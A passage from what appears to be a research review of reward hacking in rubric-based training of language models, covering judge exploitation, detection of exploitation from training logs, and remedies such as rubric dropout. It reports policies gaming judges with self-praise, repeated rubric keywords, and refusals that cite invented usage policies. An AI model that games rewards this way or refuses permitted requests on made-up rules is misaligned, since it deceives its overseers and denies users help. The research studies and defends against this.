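Wang and colleagues attribute the timing to how common a feature is in good responses compared with poor ones. They measure this with an odds ratio over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. If 10% of good responses and 20% of poor ones contain self-praise, the ratio is (0.1 / 0.9) / (0.2 / 0.8), or 0.44. A ratio near 1 means the feature is about equally common in both. When the ratio is low, the feature is more common in poor responses, so responses that earn the bonus tend to get lower ordinary scores and the policy takes longer to learn the feature.

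The explanation is plausible, and the order within each task fits it perfectly. But three runs would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and both sets of three would do so one time in 36. Self-praise also comes last in both tasks, so the pattern depends on fewer than six distinct cases. For the two features that the policy never exploited, Wang and colleagues' explanation is instead that the policy rarely produced them. Both factors also mattered in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues.

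The features a policy finds early don't always spread fast. Once exploitation began, most features became at least 40% more common within 100 steps, including the self-praise, which started late. The exception was the fixed format, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature directly. It produced the wording every time, the blessings in 98.7% of attempts and the self-praise in 95%, but the format in only 66%. Features that are hard to write may therefore spread slowly, though only one slow case supports this.

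Exploitation also made the policies worse at their tasks. Training on the ordinary score alone raised the HealthBench result from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, all three policies that had exploited a bonus scored between 23.7 and 27.3, below the untrained model's 31.7. Scores on Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares responses, often did not reflect this decline. The instruction-following policy that had learned to praise itself scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a bonus.

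A fixed bonus of 0.5 for one obvious feature is cruder than a real judge's biases, but self-praise also appears without an artificial bonus. Mahmoud and colleagues report that He and colleagues saw policies fool the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers in the AdvancedIF work. Shan and Shao describe a similar pattern, in which a response repeats the rubric's keywords, as in "I have ensured safety", without doing what the rubric requires. They present this as their own synthesis of the literature, not as an established finding.

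### Detecting exploitation from the training logs

Because CHERRL records when exploitation began, researchers can also use it to test detection methods. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from a training run, but not the separate bonus. The agent compares early responses with late ones, hypothesizes what changed, and writes short programs to measure how often the suspected feature appears. It then narrows down the training step at which the feature became common.

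| Detector | Runs detected, out of 6 | Total error in steps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, using Qwen3.5-plus | 6 | 120 |
| A general coding agent, using the same model | 6 | 198 |
| A general coding agent, using Claude Opus | 6 | 274 |
| A monitor that examines sampled steps one at a time | 3 | 217 on the three it detected |

More than two thirds of the best agent's error came from the fixed-format run, whose start was the most uncertain. Its error on each of the other five runs was at most 16 steps. The monitor probably did badly because a polite closing line looks harmless in a single response and becomes suspicious only when nearly every response has one and earlier responses didn't. Giving the monitor the scores as well didn't help it find the other three cases.

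All six runs in this comparison contained exploitation, so it doesn't measure how often a detector raises a false alarm. False alarms are a practical concern because successful training also makes some features more common. For example, a policy that has learned to recommend emergency care for head injuries will repeat that advice, and a detector has to distinguish this useful habit from one that raises the score without improving the response.

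### When the reference judge is fooled too

Mahmoud et al. and Wang et al. both measure exploitation against a judge they treat as more trustworthy. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which that assumption failed. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu et al. (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores. Some of these smaller judges reasoned before scoring, and others scored immediately. The researchers then used each smaller judge to train several policies. The judges gave each response a single score from 0 to 9 rather than a verdict on each criterion, so the results may not carry over fully to rubric rewards.

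Policies trained under the judges that didn't reason showed the familiar failure, earning higher and higher training rewards while their scores from the reference judge fell. Giving these judges rubrics written by the reference judge didn't solve the problem. Policies trained under the reasoning judges also earned very high scores from the reference judge. Before training, the two kinds of judge had agreed with the reference judge to a fairly similar degree, so testing them on fixed responses would have done little to predict this difference.

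The high scores were undeserved because the policies had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and then declare the refusal appropriate. GPT-OSS-120B gave these responses high scores even though the judging prompt included a rule against responses designed to win high scores. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, also scored them highly, and a small Llama policy ranked above much stronger models in a creative writing test.

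The reasoning judges had learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning, and they may have inherited its weaknesses along with its standards. A reference judge from another developer is less likely to share those weaknesses, which supports Mahmoud and colleagues' use of three model families, but GPT-4.1's mistake shows that a different model isn't always enough. Separate criteria might make this trick harder, because a refusal that cites an invented policy would fail a criterion that requires advising the daughter to take her father to hospital. A person reading a handful of the responses would have noticed the problem, although both the training reward and the reference score indicated success.

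## What makes rubric rewards harder to exploit?

A policy can earn undeserved reward because the judge credits responses with meeting criteria they don't meet, or because the rubric omits qualities that matter. Most remedies address only one of these faults. In one study, rewarding a different random subset of the criteria at each training step reduced the decline in quality late in training but did not prevent it. In that study's science test, stopping training at the right moment would have preserved more quality than varying the criteria did.

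| Remedy | Fault it addresses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reward a random subset of criteria | Tricks that rely on a few criteria, whichever fault allows them | Grades from a stronger model |
| Write new criteria during training | Incomplete rubric | Benchmarks, mostly graded by models |
| Add criteria against known tricks | Both faults, but only for those tricks | A few examples |
| Refine the rubric with excellent answers | Incomplete rubric | Grades from models |
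| Use or train a better judge | Judge error | Human verdicts, used to check the judge |
| Limit length | Incomplete rubric | Tests of larger methods that include a limit |
| Stop early | Neither, but it limits the damage | Grades from stronger models |

In these tests, people never compared policies trained with and without the remedy. The evidence that responses improved comes from grading by language models and from a few answer keys.

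### Varying which criteria count

A rubric that never changes gives the policy a fixed target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, point out that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across many prompts. A policy that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary can collect those points everywhere, whatever the summary contains. Their method leaves a random share of each rubric's criteria out of the reward, always keeping at least three, and draws a new subset at every training step:

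reward = weights of the kept criteria that the rollout satisfies / weights of all kept criteria

The judge still grades the whole rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra judging and the developer can log the full score.

All rollouts for a prompt must be graded on the same subset of criteria, because GRPO compares them with each other. The worked example has four criteria: emergency assessment (1.0), the bleeding risk (0.7), which blood thinner he takes (0.3) and no ibuprofen (0.9). Rollout 1 satisfies all of them except the blood thinner question, while rollout 2 satisfies only the first and last. If the method dropped the emergency criterion for rollout 1 but the bleeding criterion for rollout 2, rollout 1 would score 1.6 / 1.9, or 0.84, and rollout 2 would score 1.9 / 2.2, or 0.86. Rollout 2 would score higher even though rollout 1 satisfies the same criteria and one more. With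 a shared subset, rollout 1 can't score below rollout 2.

Dropping the same criteria for every rollout can still remove the most important one. On a step that drops the criterion for emergency advice, rollout 4 earns 0.53 for explaining the bleeding and asking about the drug, although it suggests ibuprofen. Rollout 2, which sends the man to hospital, earns 0.47. Yang and colleagues mention exempting some criteria from dropout as a possible extension, but they didn't try it.

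On average, dropout doesn't change what the reward favours. If the method drops each criterion with probability f, a rollout's lead over its group shrinks to 1 − f of its former size, and GRPO's rescaling cancels the shrinkage. What dropout adds is noise. Before the rescaling, the variance of the lead is

f(1 − f) × (d₁² + d₂² + …)

where each d is one criterion's contribution to the lead. At 50% dropout, a lead of 1 that comes from a single criterion becomes 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The same lead spread evenly over ten criteria also averages 0.5, but its standard deviation is only 0.16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a less steady reward than an answer that is better in many ways.

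The researchers offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism. The same intuition suggests that dropout should do little to deter a policy from padding its reply with a little material for every criterion, because the policy's advantage is then spread over many criteria.

To test the method, they trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the reference judge, graded responses to prompts outside the training set. The medical prompts came from HealthBench Hard and the science ones from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions.

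Without dropout, the reference judge's medical score for the largest policy peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising and reached 72%. The table averages the reference scores over steps 400 to 600, after the decline began.

| Test and policy size | No dropout | About 30% dropout | About 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
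| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Even with 50% dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The training judge also remained far too generous. Late in training, it passed 37% of all medical criteria when the reference judge rejected them, compared with 40% without dropout. For science criteria, the share was 30% with dropout and 37% without.

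The medical gains are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same experiment. The 3% gain on HealthBench Hard reported in the abstract comes from the 4-billion-parameter policy at 50% dropout. A repeat of that run scored 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science gains for the largest policy are more convincing because they are about twice the difference between repeated runs and appear at both dropout rates, although each comes from a single run. In medicine, policies trained with dropout rates from 20% to 60% averaged between 27.7 and 30.1 late in training, too close together to identify the best rate.

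Length may explain part of the science result. Late in training without dropout, every science response reached the length limit, and cutting responses off can lower a policy's score by many points, as it did in the Berkeley comparison of judges. A longer limit or a length penalty might have recovered some of the same points as dropout, but the study didn't test either one.

### Dropping near-duplicates together

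Randomly dropping criteria during training works poorly when the criteria overlap. For example, one medical rubric grades answers about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires an explanation that mentions ligament laxity, and another requires that exact phrase. If each criterion is dropped independently half the time, both are absent on only a quarter of training steps. On the other steps, at least one still rewards the phrase.

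Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit with probability f. If a group contains r duplicates, they all disappear with probability f, compared with fʳ if they were dropped independently. When f is 1/2, two duplicates therefore disappear together half the time instead of a quarter of the time. A program forms the groups before training by comparing the criteria's meanings, without using any verdicts. Similar criteria are not always redundant, however. In a rubric for a question about dice, one group combines listing the six possible outcomes with using correct terminology, which are different requirements.

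Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than independent dropout across both fields and all three model sizes. The largest gain, 25.9 against 23.1, came from the 4-billion-parameter medical policy. The researchers had trained that policy twice with each method, and in the earlier pair of runs Block Dropout scored lower, 25.1 against 26.2. The other five comparisons, which all favor Block Dropout, are therefore stronger evidence for it than the size of any one gain.

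### Writing new criteria during training

Dropout can't penalize a fault that the rubric never mentions. RubricArmor looks for such faults before training, but some appear only after the policy has changed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria during training.

At each training step, one method samples eight responses from the current policy and eight from a comparison model, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. Another language model, o3-mini, compares the responses in pairs, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns the useful ones into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight criteria to the human-written rubric before calculating the reward.

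In one example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric rewards saying that limewater turns milky. Two replies say so and earn full marks. One adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. Comparing the replies can reveal this difference, and a new criterion can then reward the better one.

The researchers also derive a limit on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead an update:

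error in the update ≤ typical size of the policy's gradient × total weight of the missing criteria

Each valid new criterion lowers the limit. But the derivation assumes the judge's verdicts are correct, so it doesn't account for a judge that passes replies it should fail. A criterion that o3-mini invents for a bad reason could also make the reward worse.

The method was tested on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The GPQA column shows policies trained on expert science and mathematics prompts, and the other columns show policies trained on general prompts.

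| Training reward | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 | 36.2 |
| Plus fixed general criteria | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 | 36.6 |
| Plus criteria from single responses | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 | 33.6 |
| Plus comparisons with the original model | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 | 37.6 |
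| Plus comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 | 38.1 |

Human-written rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but the whole gain disappeared after adjusting for length. Adding criteria from comparisons raised it by a further 8 to 9 points, of which 2.4 to 3.5 remained after the same adjustment. On GPQA-Diamond, the best gain over human-written rubrics alone was 1.9 points, or about four questions.

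Rezaei and colleagues found better benchmark scores, but their results don't show that exploitation decreased. They used the study's human grades of responses to 1,000 prompts to choose the training judge, and they didn't track that judge against a stronger one. Some of the new criteria do target gaming, such as one against listing too many details.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses changing rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and writes research reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a permanent set of criteria for each question, based on documents found by a search. During training, GPT-4.1 also reads the agent's rollouts and the material found in them. It then writes positive criteria for valuable information that the rubric lacks and negative criteria for bad habits, such as copying sources word for word so that every citation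 appears accurate.

To keep the rubric short, the method discards any added criterion on which all rollouts score the same, then keeps those whose scores vary most. These give GRPO the most to learn from, but scores can also vary because the judge is inconsistent or the policy has begun to exploit the judge's errors. Yang and colleagues raise this concern about POW3R, a related method that gives more weight to criteria with widely varying scores. In their medical test, POW3R finished 1.2 points below ordinary training, but the result is inconclusive because it comes from a single run.

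Removing the rubric criteria that change during training from DR Tulu lowered its average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened as training continued. In a separate test of fixed rubrics over 500 steps, general criteria barely changed the average on four benchmarks, from 54.7 to 54.8. Criteria that a model wrote from memory raised it to 55.6, and criteria based on a search to 56.7. Access to current information may therefore help about as much as updating the rubric.

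Shan and Shao warn that when the rubric and the policy change together, they can reinforce each other's mistakes and the criteria can drift from their original purpose. A changing rubric also makes the reward harder to monitor, because a reward of 0.8 at step 500 may represent a different standard from 0.8 at step 100. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not always bring better benchmark results. Developers who change the rubric during training need a separate test with fixed criteria.

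### Adding penalties for known tricks

In early AdvancedIF runs, self-praise such as "all instructions are followed" fooled the judge. To stop this, He et al. added two criteria to every rubric. The response must be free of odd additions, such as long self-evaluations, and it must be complete, without a cut-off last sentence.

These criteria are powerful because the reward is all-or-nothing, so a response that fails either one earns nothing. In a weighted sum, self-praise could gain more points on other criteria than a small penalty takes away. The criteria help with judge error as well as an incomplete rubric, because they have the judge look for the text that misleads it.

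The researchers say the two criteria fully solved the problem, but their evidence is a qualitative comparison. When they removed the criteria, the policy tended to return to self-praise and overlong responses. They don't report how often this happened or whether the policy found another way to exploit the reward.

A fixed list can cover only the tricks its author has already seen. In the comparison by Rezaei and colleagues, fixed general criteria helped on some tests, but on every test they did worse than criteria written during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a broader remedy, giving faults a larger share of the rubric's total weight, but nobody has tested it yet.

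### Distinguishing the very best answers

As a policy improves, more of its rollouts satisfy the whole rubric, and the reward can no longer separate good replies from excellent ones. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that errors among the best replies do the most damage. Their analysis ranks the original model's responses from 0 (worst) to 1 (best) and assumes that training is free to find the best policy for a given penalty on drifting from that model. The trained policy then produces a response at rank u in proportion to

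e^(u / β)

where β is the size of the penalty. With β at 1, the top tenth of responses by reward make up 15% of what the trained policy writes. With β at 0.1, they make up 63%, and the bottom half make up less than 1%. Mistakes in ranking poor responses then hardly matter, because the policy seldom writes them. But if the reward reverses the order of the top tenth, strong optimization pushes the policy toward the 90th percentile instead of the best replies.

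The analysis assumes that the reward depends only on a response's true quality. A judge that gives full marks to any response that contains a certain phrase breaks this assumption, because two equally bad responses can then earn different rewards. The analysis therefore applies better to rubrics that are too easy than to judges that a policy can fool.

In the method that follows from it, GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers from a set written by strong models and refines the rubric to separate them. This can repeat several times before training starts. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with the resulting rubrics. The health results were:

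| Rubric | Win rate against Qwen3-8B | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined with four pairs of excellent answers | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| The same, with answers from more varied models | 34.4% | 35.1% |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and decided the win rates, so the first column partly measures how well the policy learned GPT-4.1's preferences. The researchers did this deliberately to study the rubric without a mismatch between its author's standards and its grader's. HealthBench is a better check because physicians wrote its criteria, and the gain there was 5 points. Zhang and colleagues report that the refined rubrics reduced over-optimization in longer runs. But the method doesn't correct the judge's errors, and finer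 distinctions may be harder to judge.

### The cost of better judging

The most direct way to fix judge error is to replace the judge. In the dropout study, GPT-4o-mini cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $3 and $15, which is 20 and 25 times as much.

The cost of grading depends as much on the number of responses as on the judge's price. The size of the science dataset and the length of the run imply about 64 prompts per step and roughly 614,000 rollouts over 600 steps. At 3,000 input and 1,000 output tokens per judge call, GPT-4o-mini would cost about $650 for the run and Sonnet about $15,000. Using Sonnet only to check 703 test responses every 20 steps would cost about $500. These checks would reveal a decline in quality but wouldn't correct the reward.

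Developers can also train a cheaper judge. He et al. trained Llama 4 Maverick on human verdicts, first by imitation on about 5,000 prompts and then by reinforcement learning on about 14,000. Its F1 score for agreement with people rose from 0.515 to 0.728, close to o3-mini's 0.723. They found that the policy exploited the untrained judge more easily, but again the evidence is qualitative. The trained judge could also miss tricks that did not appear in the responses people graded.

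Training can still improve a model when the judge is weak. When Shao and colleagues replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started from, the average score after 1,000 steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with the GPT models and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. Combining two inexpensive judges is another option, though the results described earlier were mixed. Where a program can check a criterion, using one removes the judge's error and takes almost no compute.

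### Limiting length and stopping early

A length penalty makes up for rubrics that reward each added fact but not brevity. A program can count the words, so the policy can't use persuasive wording to get around the limit. But a word count doesn't distinguish padding from necessary detail, and a short reply can still put the advice to go to hospital last. The research-plan study penalized excess length, but the experts' comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

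Early stopping leaves both faults in place and ends training before they do much harm. In the dropout study, the largest policy's peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, at 31.5% and 31.2% in medicine and 69.8% and 67.5% in science. Without dropout, stopping at the science peak would have kept a score about 10 points above the late average with 50% dropout. (The peak is the best of many noisy scores, so it is probably a little too high.)

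To find the peak, a developer needs periodic grades from a stronger judge or a cheaper warning signal such as the self-internalization gap. Dropout reduces the decline if training continues past the peak. By step 600, the largest science policy had fallen to about 46% without dropout and 53% with it.
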